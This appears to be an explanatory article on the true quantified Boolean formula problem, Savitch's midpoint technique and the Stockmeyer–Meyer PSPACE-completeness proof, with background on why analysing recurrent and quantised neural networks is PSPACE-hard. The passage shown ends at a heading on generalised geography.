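# True quantified Boolean formulas (TQBF) and the PSPACE-hardness of analysing neural networks

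## Quantified formulas, polynomial memory and the questions asked of networks

The true quantified Boolean formula problem (TQBF) asks whether a given logical formula is true. Each variable in the formula can be true or false and is introduced by "there exists" or "for all". TQBF is the standard example of a problem as hard as any that a computer can decide with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. If a fast method for another problem would also give a fast method for TQBF, theorists consider that other problem very hard in the worst case. Two 2020 papers applied this reasoning to neural networks. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* studied networks whose neurons fire over time, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* studied networks that compute with rounded numbers.

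### Formulas and quantifiers

A Boolean variable has one of two values, true or false. A Boolean formula combines such variables with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"). A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a string of literals with ∨ between them, so one true literal is enough to make the clause true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a string of clauses with ∧ between them, so every clause has to hold at once. In 3-CNF no clause has more than three literals:

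(x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ w)

Setting x and y to true makes this formula true, whatever z and w are. A choice of values satisfies a formula if it makes the formula true, and the satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether a given formula has a satisfying choice.

Until its variables have values, a formula like this one is neither true nor false. Quantifiers settle the matter. The formula ∃x φ is true when at least one value of x makes φ true, and ∀x φ is true when both values do. A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) has a quantifier for every variable:

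Q₁x₁ Q₂x₂ … Qₙxₙ φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where each Qᵢ is ∃ or ∀

The part without quantifiers, φ, is the matrix. With no free variables, a QBF is either true or false, and TQBF is the problem of deciding which. Beame (2016) points out in *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch’s Theorem* that two familiar problems are special cases of TQBF. If every quantifier is ∃, TQBF is SAT, the problem of deciding whether φ has a satisfying assignment. If every quantifier is ∀, it is the problem of deciding whether φ is a tautology, meaning that φ is true under every assignment.

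Formulas that mix the two quantifiers are harder to read because the order of the quantifiers matters. The course notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* show this by putting the quantifiers in both orders in front of the matrix (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y). The left clause fails only when x and y are both false, and the right clause only when both are true, so the matrix is equivalent to x ≠ y.

- ∀x∃y (x ≠ y). Take x = true: y = false works. Take x = false: y = true works. Each value of x has a partner, so the formula is true.
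- ∃y∀x (x ≠ y). Here one value of y has to serve for both values of x. Try y = true: it fails when x is true. Try y = false: it fails when x is false. There is no third value to try, so the formula is false.

Swapping two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind, as in ∃x∃y and ∃y∃x, never changes whether a formula is true. Swapping an ∃ with a neighbouring ∀ can change it, even though the matrix, the part of the formula without quantifiers, stays the same. Theorists call each switch between ∃ and ∀ an alternation.

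### The formula as a game

A quantified formula is often easier to understand as a game. Two players set the variables from left to right, and each sees all the earlier choices. One player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the matrix true, while the other sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. The ∃ player has a winning strategy if and only if the formula is true (Thorstensen, *PSPACE-completeness*, lecture slides). In ∀x∃y (x ≠ y), the ∃ player moves second and wins by picking the opposite of the opponent's choice. In ∃y∀x (x ≠ y), the ∃ player moves first and loses because the opponent can copy the choice.

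The resemblance to board games is real. Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* describes the hardest problems for polynomial memory as finding winning strategies in two-player games such as chess and Go. (For this to be exact the board has to be able to grow, and the rules have to cap the number of moves.)

A strategy is much bigger than a list of moves because, for each ∃ variable, it must contain a reply to every combination of values that the opponent may already have chosen. These replies form a truth table over the earlier ∀ variables. If the formula has k ∀ variables, a table can have up to 2ᵏ rows, the count given in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. In ∀x∃y (x ≠ y), the table for y has two rows. With fifty ∀ variables, a table can have more than 10¹⁵ rows.

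In SAT, you can show that a formula is satisfiable by giving one value per variable, which others can then check. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence that a QBF is true. *PSPACE-Complete Problems* cites this apparent lack as part of the reason people believe TQBF is harder than SAT.

### Time, memory and the complexity classes

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of problems, which are infinite collections of yes/no instances, so a single formula has no complexity of its own. The usual measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out, is how a program's worst case grows with the input length n, where the worst case is the most steps the program needs on any input of that length. Memory use is measured the same way. A program runs in polynomial time if its worst-case number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power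 of n, such as n² or n⁵.

Length here means the number of symbols written down, so a short numeral can represent a very large number. In the encyclopedia's example, a 60-digit binary numeral can represent a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds. Theorists call a short description of an exponentially large object a succinct encoding. A program given such an encoding may have to handle the large object, even though its time and memory limits depend on the length of the short description.

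| Class | What puts a problem in the class |
|---|---|
| P | Some program solves it in polynomial time |
| NP | Every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment |
| coNP | Every no-instance has such a certificate. For tautology, it is an assignment that makes the formula false |
| PSPACE | Some program solves it with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
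| EXPTIME | Some program solves it in time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
| NEXPTIME | Every yes-instance has a certificate that may be exponentially long, and a program can check it in exponential time |

The polynomial hierarchy (PH) lies between NP and PSPACE, and each of its levels allows one more alternation between ∃ and ∀ than the level below. NP is the first-level class that starts with ∃, since its problems have the form "there exists a certificate that passes the check". coNP is the first-level class that starts with ∀. At the second level, a problem can have the form "there exists a string u such that for all strings v the check on x, u and v succeeds", where x is the instance, u and v have polynomial length and the check takes polynomial time. Bun (2023), in *PH via oracles, alternation*, writes this level as ∃u∀v. The other second-level class starts with ∀. Because u and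 v can each contain many bits, the number of quantifiers can grow with the instance, but the number of alternations is fixed at each level. In TQBF, longer formulas can have more alternations, which is why TQBF is not known to belong to any level of PH.

Thorstensen draws the same distinction with trees. A problem in P is a tree without branching. An NP problem is a tree of OR nodes, where one good branch is enough, and a coNP problem is a tree of AND nodes, where every branch has to be good. TQBF mixes the two kinds of node throughout the tree.

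The known inclusions form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXPTIME

with coNP beside NP. The reasons are short. A program that runs for polynomial time has no time to fill more than polynomial memory, so P lies inside PSPACE. NP does too, because a program can try every certificate in turn and wipe its memory between attempts, and the same trick covers the higher rungs of the hierarchy. As for EXPTIME, a machine with s bits of memory can be in only about 2ˢ different configurations. If it runs for longer than that, it has repeated one, and will go round the same loop for ever.

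Theorists mostly don't know which of these inclusions are strict. They have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, so at least one inclusion between the two must be strict, but they cannot say which. Most believe that P ≠ PSPACE, though Beame notes that P = PSPACE is still consistent with everything known. The belief rests on an observation that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gives in the magazine article *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time*: "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time." Williams supplied some of the best evidence for it in 2025, when he proved that any computation of t steps needs only about √t bits of memory, as Today Headline's *New Proof Dramatically Compresses Space Needed for Computation* reports. That is a large saving, but √t and t are still powers of one another, so the result does not separate P from PSPACE. To do that, someone would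 have to find a problem that can be solved in polynomial memory but not in polynomial time.

P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. Since NP lies inside PSPACE, a proof of P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, but a proof of P ≠ PSPACE would not by itself settle P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P, a theorem that Bun includes in his notes, and every problem with a fixed number of quantifier alternations can be solved in polynomial time. Even then, it would remain open whether TQBF can be. So a proof that a question about networks is as hard as TQBF is stronger evidence against a fast general method than a proof that it is as hard as SAT.

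Several recent announcements bear on these conjectures. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for 3-CNF formulas, that it claims runs in less than exponential time. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the running time is still not polynomial, and independent experts were organising a review. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations built from additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It does not by itself imply P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes. P versus NP was still open when Axios published *AI’s assault on the impossible*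 (2026) on 29 November.

### Reductions, and which way they run

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time program that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If a reduction exists, anyone with a fast method for B can also solve A quickly by translating the instance and solving the result. B is therefore at least as hard as A, apart from the polynomial time needed for the translation.

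A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. A proof from the early 1970s showed that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. Because reductions can be chained, reducing TQBF to a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is PSPACE-hard.

To show that a question about networks is PSPACE-hard, one has to start from an arbitrary QBF and build a network from it, so that the answer to the question about the network determines whether the formula is true. Proofs of this kind use small pieces of network, called gadgets, to represent variables, quantifiers and clauses. Beginners very often reverse the direction and rewrite the question as a QBF. This shows only that the question is no harder than TQBF, an upper limit that is often good news. For example, putting ∃ in front of every variable turns a SAT instance into a QBF with the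 same answer, so SAT reduces to TQBF. This reduction shows that TQBF is at least as hard as SAT, but it doesn't show that SAT is PSPACE-hard.

The definition also needs to limit reductions to polynomial time. If a reduction could use polynomial memory and unlimited time, it could solve any instance of a PSPACE problem outright and then output a fixed yes-instance or no-instance of B to match. *Space Complexity*, a set of slides, notes that every PSPACE problem would then reduce to every B with at least one yes-instance and one no-instance, however trivial B was, which would make the term "hard" meaningless.

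### Three kinds of network

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b for a fixed matrix of weights A and a fixed vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; some layers, usually the last, may skip it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes

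ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms together always equal x₂, so the output is exactly the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then keeps the shape and changes the weights:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), this network outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, each close to the larger input. But on (100, 0) it outputs 107.9, where the maximum is 100. Nothing in the first three outputs suggested an error that large. The error is easy to find by hand in a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, but networks in use can have millions of weights.

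A recurrent network has connections that run in loops, so its activity continues over time. In a recurrent threshold network, every neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock, and a neuron switches on when the weighted sum of the signals from the previous tick reaches its threshold. Such a network can run for a long time before its output changes. For example, three rings of 7, 11 and 13 neurons can each pass a single pulse around. An input neuron starts all three pulses at once, and an output neuron fires only if the pulse was at the last position in every ring on the previous tick. The pulses first reach those positions together at tick 1,001, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, so the output neuron of this 33-neuron network first fires at tick 1,002. A network of n threshold neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, but storing the current pattern takes only n bits. A simulation can therefore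 run for an enormous time in very little memory, which is possible within PSPACE because the class limits memory but not time.

A quantised network computes with numbers that have a fixed number of bits. Engineers quantise networks to save memory and energy. Rounding and overflow are then part of the network's behaviour. With eight bits for the numbers 0 to 255, for example, the sum 250 + 10 does not fit, and the result is 4 or 255, depending on the design. Conditions on such a network can refer to single bits of an input or output and combine them with logical operations, which makes them bit-vector specifications. The number of bits per value, the bit-width, is part of the problem's description. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* writes it in binary, a succinct encoding in which twenty digits are enough to specify numbers a million bits wide.

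### What people ask about them

The most common question is whether some input that meets a given condition leads to an output that meets another given condition. This is called the verification problem. The output condition usually describes something bad, so the desired answer is "no". For example, given an image classifier and a picture of a stop sign, one can ask whether the network puts any picture within a small distance ε of this one in a different class. Given two networks, one much smaller than the other, one can ask whether they choose different classes for any input. If they don't, the small one can safely replace the large one, as Bollig remarks. Both questions begin with a single ∃ over inputs, but for a ReLU network the variables range over real numbers, while in a QBF they can only be true or false. Other questions already contain an alternation. For example, a network can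 produce every possible output if ∀y∃x N(x) = y, where N(x) is the output of the network on input x.

A common question about a recurrent network is whether it ever reaches a given state. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* uses a simple version, in which only the input neuron is switched on at the start and the problem is to decide whether the output neuron ever fires. This problem has no quantifiers and involves no search over inputs, because the starting state determines everything that follows. It is difficult only because the output neuron may take a very long time to fire. Questions of this form were asked about other systems before they were applied to networks, and Beame lists "does this computer system get into a bad state?" among the practical problems that are PSPACE-complete.

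People also want to know which inputs, or which parts of a network, account for what it does. One of Bollig's examples is a network that decides on loans. Let K be the set of features that the decision may legitimately depend on, which excludes gender and ethnicity. The network passes if any two applicants who agree on every feature in K get the same decision. When K is fixed in advance, this is a "for all" question about pairs of inputs. Someone who wants an explanation of the network, however, has to find K and would like it to be small. They ask whether there exists a set K of at most, say, five features such that all pairs of inputs that agree on K get the same decision, which has the form ∃ followed by ∀. One can also ask whether a small set of neurons produces the behaviour with all the others switched off. If it has to do so on every input, the form is again ∃ followed by ∀.

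## The proof that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, 1970–1973

In 1972 Larry Stockmeyer, a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser Albert Meyer classified quantified Boolean formulas by their number of alternations. For each k, they took the true formulas that start with ∃ and switch quantifier k − 1 times, and showed that recognising them is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. For k = 1 the problem is SAT. They then proved that the union of these sets, which they called B_ω and theorists now call TQBF, is PSPACE-complete. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, traces their proof to a memory-saving technique that Walter Savitch published in 1970.

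The theorem states that TQBF is in PSPACE and is PSPACE-hard. Proving membership takes only a few lines, but proving hardness takes longer because the obvious formula is exponentially long and has to be shortened.

### Evaluating a formula in little memory

From here on, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The algorithm for TQBF follows the meaning of the quantifiers directly. Given Q₁x₁ Q₂x₂ … Qₙxₙ φ:

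1. If no quantifiers are left, φ contains only constants. Compute its value and return it.
2. Otherwise set x₁ = 0 and run the algorithm on the rest of the formula. Keep the answer, which is one bit, and erase all the other working.
3. Set x₁ = 1 and run the algorithm on the rest again, in the memory that step 2 has just freed.
4. If Q₁ is ∃, return 1 if at least one of the two answers is 1. If Q₁ is ∀, return 1 only if both are.

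Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, gives ∃x∀y∃z [(x ∨ y) ∧ z] as an example of a true formula. The algorithm works through it like this:

| x | y | Matrix at z = 0 | Matrix at z = 1 | Answer for ∃z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The quantifier on y is ∀, so the answer for x = 0 is 1 only if both of the top two rows end in 1. Only one does, so the answer is 0. Both rows for x = 1 end in 1, so the answer there is 1. The quantifier on x is ∃, so the formula is true if the answer is 1 for at least one value of x, and it is for x = 1.

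Suppose we stop the algorithm at the sixth of the eight assignments, x = 1, y = 0, z = 1. It has already evaluated the matrix five times, but besides the formula, its memory holds only the three current values and two one-bit answers: x = 0 gave 0, and z = 0 gave 0 for the current x and y.

How much memory does the algorithm need in general? Let m be the length of the formula and S(n) the memory for n variables. Rao (2018), in *Lecture 12*, has the algorithm write out a fresh copy of the formula each time it fixes a variable, with the constant filled in. The copy takes memory proportional to m. The two recursive calls use the same space one after the other, so the cost of a call counts once:

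S(n) = S(n − 1) + O(m), and therefore S(n) = O(m·n)

Here O(m) means "at most a constant times m". If the algorithm had kept the working of both calls, the first term would have been 2·S(n − 1) and the total would have been exponential. A slightly more careful program can avoid the copies by keeping the original formula and a list of the values chosen so far.

With 30 variables, such a program may visit 2³⁰ assignments, about 1.07 billion. It stores one partial assignment and a list of answers, at most 30 bits each, plus the formula and some scratch space for computing the matrix. At a billion assignments a second, visiting them all takes about a second. With 100 variables, the assignment and the list grow to at most 100 bits each, but the run takes about 40 trillion years. Stopping early, for instance when the first value of an ∃ variable works, often shortens the run, but not for every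 formula. TQBF is still in PSPACE however long the run takes, because PSPACE limits memory and not time.

### A computation as a path

The hardness half of the proof must cover every program that needs only polynomial memory. For each such program, the reduction must turn an input x into a formula that is true exactly when the program accepts x. The proof models the program as a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite set of states, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next.

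A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment: its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. In an example of Bun's, the machine is in state q₇ with its head on the third cell of the tape 10010. Under one of its rules, it writes 0, moves left and enters state q₄. In the next configuration, the machine is in state q₄ with its head on the second cell, and the tape is still 10010.

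Let s be the number of bits in the description of one configuration. For a machine with polynomial memory, s is polynomial in the length of the input. The machine has at most 2ˢ configurations and, by the argument that puts PSPACE inside EXPTIME, loops forever once it repeats one, so if it accepts, it does so within 2ˢ steps. By convention, the machine erases its tape and moves its head back to the left end before accepting, so there is only one accepting configuration. The machine therefore accepts x exactly when there is a path of at most 2ˢ steps from the starting configuration, with x on the tape, to the accepting configuration.

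The reduction has to construct a formula about the machine's run without simulating it, because 2ˢ steps are far too many to simulate in a polynomial-time translation.

Stephen Cook had faced a similar task in 1971, when he showed that every NP problem reduces to SAT. His formula has a separate group of variables for the configuration at each step, and clauses that make each configuration follow from the one before. A program that checks NP certificates runs for polynomially many steps, so the formula has polynomial length. A PSPACE machine may run for 2ˢ steps, which would make the formula too long to write down when s = 100. Even with s = 20, there are up to 1,048,575 configurations between the first and the last, and at 20 bits each they need almost 21 million variables.

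### Savitch's midpoint

A nondeterministic machine may have several rules for the same state and symbol, and it accepts if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. In *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, Savitch (1970) studied how much memory an ordinary, deterministic machine needs to find out whether such a sequence exists. He recast the question as one about mazes, in which each configuration is a room and each possible step is a one-way corridor. The machine accepts if a path leads from the start room to a goal room.

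The usual way to search a maze is to mark every room already visited, which for 2ˢ rooms takes 2ˢ bits. Savitch found a method that needs only about s² bits. Write Reachᵢ(c, d) for the statement that configuration d is reachable from configuration c in at most 2ⁱ steps. For i = 0 this is easy to check: either c and d are the same, or a single step leads from c to d. For larger i, a path of at most 2ⁱ⁺¹ steps has a configuration near its middle, m, with at most 2ⁱ steps on either side. Conversely, two paths of at most 2ⁱ steps that meet at m join into one of at most 2ⁱ⁺¹. So

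Reachᵢ₊₁(c, d) holds exactly when, for some m, both Reachᵢ(c, m) and Reachᵢ(m, d) hold.

Savitch's procedure tries every possible midpoint m in turn. For each m, it checks the left half of the path, keeps a one-bit answer, and reuses the same memory to check the right half. At each of the s levels of recursion, it stores only the two endpoints and the current midpoint, which take about 3s bits.

For s = 20, the maze has about a million rooms. The procedure needs about 1,200 bits of memory, compared with more than a million for marking rooms, but it can be extremely slow. At every level it may try 2²⁰ midpoints and make two calls for each, so it may carry out (2²¹)²⁰ = 2⁴²⁰ one-step checks, a number with 127 digits.

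By Savitch's theorem, if a nondeterministic machine uses memory S(n), and S(n) is at least log n, then a deterministic machine can simulate it using memory proportional to S(n)². The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so with polynomial memory, nondeterministic machines can solve only the problems that deterministic machines can. To prove that a problem is in PSPACE, it is therefore enough to give a procedure that solves it in polynomial memory, even if the procedure guesses.

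The midpoint argument has other uses. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare introduces it with a problem about word ladders, in which one changes a word into another one letter at a time and a given automaton must accept every word along the way. The lecturer tells students that two later theorems have the same proof in more abstract form.

### The formula that doubles

Savitch's recursion appears to translate directly into logic. Its base formula, Reach₀(c, d), is true when c and d are identical or the machine can go from c to d in one step. The one-step part is Cook's construction, which represents a configuration as a row of cells, each recording its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. After one step, a cell's content depends only on its own previous content and that of its two neighbours, so the formula needs one small check per cell, the same for every cell. The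 length of Reach₀ is therefore proportional to s.

For the recursive step, translate "for some m" as ∃m, where m is a block of s Boolean variables:

Reachᵢ₊₁(c, d) = ∃m [Reachᵢ(c, m) ∧ Reachᵢ(m, d)]

This formula has the right meaning, but it contains Reachᵢ twice. Each of those contains Reachᵢ₋₁ twice, and so on down. Written out, the second level is already

Reach₂(c, d) = ∃m [∃p (Reach₀(c, p) ∧ Reach₀(p, m)) ∧ ∃q (Reach₀(m, q) ∧ Reach₀(q, d))]

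with four copies of the base formula. Reach₃ has eight, and Reachₛ has 2ˢ. If L(i) is the length of Reachᵢ, then L(i + 1) = 2·L(i) + O(s), which grows exponentially. For s = 20 there are 1,048,576 copies of the base formula.

Halving the path this way does not shorten the formula. The midpoints m, p and q are the configurations after two steps, one step and three steps. At level 20 the formula contains 1,048,575 midpoints, one for every configuration between the first and the last, so it is Cook's formula with its parts in a different order. Savitch could reuse memory for the two halves of a path because his procedure checks them at different times, but a formula must contain both halves.

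### Stockmeyer and Meyer's repair

All the quantifiers so far are ∃. Rao remarks at this point in the proof that "we haven't yet used the ∀ quantifiers", and ∀ is what makes the formula short. The two copies of Reachᵢ differ only in their endpoints, (c, m) in one and (m, d) in the other. So introduce two new blocks of s variables, a and b, to stand for the endpoints, and require Reachᵢ(a, b) whenever (a, b) is one of those two pairs:

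Reachᵢ₊₁(c, d) = ∃m ∀a ∀b [((a, b) = (c, m) ∨ (a, b) = (m, d)) → Reachᵢ(a, b)]

The arrow means "if … then". P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is the same as ¬P ∨ Q. For s = 20, the quantifiers ∀a ∀b range over 2⁴⁰ pairs, about 1.1 trillion. The left side of the arrow is false for nearly all of them, which makes the implication true whether or not Reachᵢ(a, b) holds. Only the pairs (c, m) and (m, d) make the left side true, so the formula still requires exactly Reachᵢ(c, m) and Reachᵢ(m, d), but Reachᵢ now appears only once.

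The device works like a subroutine. A programmer writes the code once, with parameters a and b, and calls it twice instead of pasting it in twice with different names.

The smallest useful example is a machine with two-bit configurations that counts 00, 01, 10, 11 and accepts at 11. Here s = 2, so the formula has two layers, and with the quantifiers at the front it reads

∃m₁ ∀a₁ ∀b₁ ∃m₂ ∀a₂ ∀b₂ [(P₁ ∧ P₂) → Reach₀(a₂, b₂)]

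- P₁ is (a₁, b₁) = (00, m₁) ∨ (a₁, b₁) = (m₁, 11)
- P₂ is (a₂, b₂) = (a₁, m₂) ∨ (a₂, b₂) = (m₂, b₁)

Choose m₁ = 10. Of the sixteen pairs that a₁ and b₁ can form, two matter.

- (00, 10), the first half of the path. Choose m₂ = 01. The pairs left to check are (00, 01) and (01, 10), and each is one step of the counter.
- (10, 11), the second half. Choose m₂ = 10. The pairs left to check are (10, 10), which are the same configuration, and (10, 11), which is one step.

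Every check succeeds, so the formula is true. The run has only three steps, so one of the four checks compares a configuration with itself. If Reach₀ required a step, Reachᵢ would mean "in exactly 2ⁱ steps", and the formula would be false even though the machine accepts. (Bun's version of Savitch's procedure includes the case of equal endpoints for the same reason.) The order of the quantifiers also matters. The first half of the path needs m₂ = 01, and the second half needs m₂ to be 10 or 11. The value can differ between the halves only because ∃m₂ comes after ∀a₁ ∀b₁. If ∃m₂ were moved to the front, the formula would be false.

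Bun presents the construction as a game in which one player claims that the path exists and the other doubts it. The first player names a configuration halfway along the supposed path. The second picks the half that seems more doubtful, and the first names a midpoint of that half. After s rounds, the first player is claiming that the two remaining endpoints are identical or a single step apart, which anyone can check. If the path exists, the first player can win by naming true midpoints, whichever halves the second picks. If it doesn't, every midpoint leaves at least one half of the claim false, and the second player can win by picking a false half each round until only an impossible step remains. In the formula, ∃m is a move of the first player and ∀a ∀b is a move of the second. The second player could also choose a pair that is neither half of the path, but would lose at once because the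 implication would then be true.

### How long the repaired formula is

Each layer adds a fixed amount of text to the formula inside it. The equation (a, b) = (c, m) holds if a agrees with c and b with m in every bit, which makes 2s comparisons of single bits, and (a, b) = (m, d) makes another 2s. To express that two bits u and v are equal, one can write (u ∧ v) ∨ (¬u ∧ ¬v), with four literals. So a layer has 16s literals and quantifies 3s variables, the blocks m, a and b. In place of the doubling, the recurrence is now

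L(i + 1) = L(i) + O(s)

and after s layers, with the base formula at the bottom, the length is s·O(s) + O(s) = O(s²). This treats each variable as a single symbol. If the names of the variables are numbers, they get slightly longer as the formula grows, which adds a factor of about log s and leaves the total polynomial.

For s = 20 the two constructions compare as follows:

| | Doubling formula | Formula with ∀ |
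|---|---|---|
| Copies of the base formula | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Blocks of variables for midpoints | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Quantified variables in all | 20,971,500 | 1,200 |
| Literals outside the base formula | 0 | 6,400 |
| Alternations | 0 | 39 |

At s = 40, the doubling formula has about 1.1 trillion copies of the base formula. The formula with ∀ has one copy, with 40 layers and 25,600 literals outside it, four times as many literals as before.

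The 1,200 variables match the 1,200 bits of Savitch's procedure because each call in his recursion stores two endpoints and a midpoint, and each layer of the formula has the corresponding variables a, b and m.

The reduction to TQBF needs all quantifiers at the front of the formula, but here each layer's quantifiers are inside the layer above. They are always on the right of an arrow whose left side doesn't mention their variables, so moving them to the front in the same order doesn't change the formula's meaning. Some strings of s bits describe no valid configuration, such as those with two heads on the tape, but they don't affect the result. The start configuration is valid and the machine's rules lead from valid configurations only to valid ones, so an invalid midpoint always fails the check on the left half of the path.

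Given x, the reduction computes s from the length of x, writes the start configuration as a string of constants, and prints s layers and one base formula. The input x appears only in the start configuration, and the rest of the formula depends on the machine and s. The reduction takes time polynomial in the length of x, even though the machine may need 2ˢ steps, and the formula is true exactly when the machine accepts. Since this works for any problem in PSPACE, TQBF is PSPACE-hard. The recursive algorithm shows that TQBF is also in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete. Fortnow writes that Stockmeyer and Meyer proved this even for formulas with a matrix in 3-CNF.

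### Why SAT offers no such saving

In a formula with only ∃, each variable has one value. If a = c and b = m, the same a and b cannot also equal m and d, so a single copy of Reachᵢ(a, b) can describe only one half of the path. The midpoints inside that copy also have one value each, but the two halves normally pass through different configurations. Describing both halves therefore requires two sets of variables, and so two copies. With ∀, one copy is enough, because the inner formula applies to every value of a and b, and the ∃ variables inside it can take different values for each pair.

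One can always remove a ∀ by replacing ∀u φ(u) with φ(0) ∧ φ(1) and giving the inner ∃ variables separate names in the two copies. But this doubles φ, and doing it for every ∀ variable makes the formula exponentially long again.

In the game for s = 20, a winning strategy for the ∃ player still needs as many midpoints as the doubling formula. It needs one for the first round, one for each of the two halves that the opponent may pick, one for each of the four quarters, and so on through 20 rounds, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575. In the doubling formula, each midpoint has its own variables, and a satisfying assignment lists them all. In the formula with ∀, the midpoints are entries in the truth tables of the ∃ player's strategy, which the formula doesn't contain.

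This explains why the construction fails without ∀, but it does not prove that no other polynomial-time translation into SAT exists. Such a translation would give every true quantified formula a short certificate, namely a satisfying assignment of the translated formula, and NP would equal PSPACE. Few theorists expect that, but nobody has ruled it out.

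## How TQBF became the usual starting point for hardness proofs, 1976–1992

Stockmeyer and Meyer's reduction had to work for every machine that stays within polynomial memory. Later authors could skip that work by reducing from TQBF. Formulas are also easier to imitate than machines, because they contain only two-valued variables, two kinds of quantifier, and clauses, with no tape, head or table of rules.

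Some early PSPACE-hardness proofs were about games. Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* cites Even and Tarjan's 1976 result for a combinatorial game and Thomas Schaefer's results in *On the complexity of some two-person perfect-information games* (1978). In both cases, deciding which player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete.

### Putting the formula in a convenient shape

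A reduction is simpler when all the formulas look alike, so authors usually convert the formula to a normal form first.

In a game where the players take turns, it helps if the quantifiers do too. The formula ∀x∀y∃z φ breaks the pattern, but one can add dummy variables, which have quantifiers but don't occur in φ:

∃u ∀x ∃w ∀y ∃z φ

Since φ doesn't contain u or w, the new formula is true exactly when the old one is. ECU's *14.5. Generalized Geography*, a page of course notes, uses this padding before its reduction. A formula with n variables needs at most n − 1 dummy variables between them, plus one at each end if the list must begin or end with a particular quantifier.

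The matrix can be in 3-CNF. Mennicke (2025), in *Complexity Theory*, notes that the conversion is the same as for formulas without quantifiers. One standard method gives each ∧ and ∨ in the matrix a new variable and adds clauses to fix its value. For u ∨ v, with new variable t, the clauses are

(¬t ∨ u ∨ v) ∧ (t ∨ ¬u) ∧ (t ∨ ¬v)

and they all hold exactly when t equals u ∨ v. The new variables are ∃ variables and go at the end of the list, because their correct values depend on all the others. At the front, t would need a single value that suited every choice of the ∀ player, and a true formula could become false.

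Lowering the limit from three literals per clause to two puts TQBF in P, according to lecture notes by Melder (2021). TQBF is also in P if every clause is a Horn clause, meaning that it has at most one literal without a ¬.

Gadgets often have room for only a few connections, so it also helps if no variable occurs often. Suppose x occurs five times. Replace the occurrences with new variables x₁ to x₅, again ∃ variables at the end of the list, and add

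(¬x ∨ x₁) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₅ ∨ x)

The clauses are implications that form a cycle, so all six variables must be equal. Now x occurs twice and each copy three times. This works even if x is a ∀ variable, because the ∃ player sets the copies after seeing x.

### The recipe

Most reductions from TQBF then have four parts:

1. A gadget for each variable, which can end up in exactly two ways, one for true and one for false, and then stays that way.
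2. A device that enforces the order of the quantifiers. The choice for x₅ may depend on x₁ to x₄ but not on x₆.
3. A checker for the matrix, which produces the outcome "yes" only if every clause contains a true literal.
4. A count showing that the whole construction has polynomial size.

The author then has to show that true formulas give yes-instances and false formulas give no-instances. Much of the work is ruling out behaviour that the gadgets may allow but that corresponds to nothing in the formula. The reductions to recurrent and quantised networks follow the same steps.

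### Generalised geography

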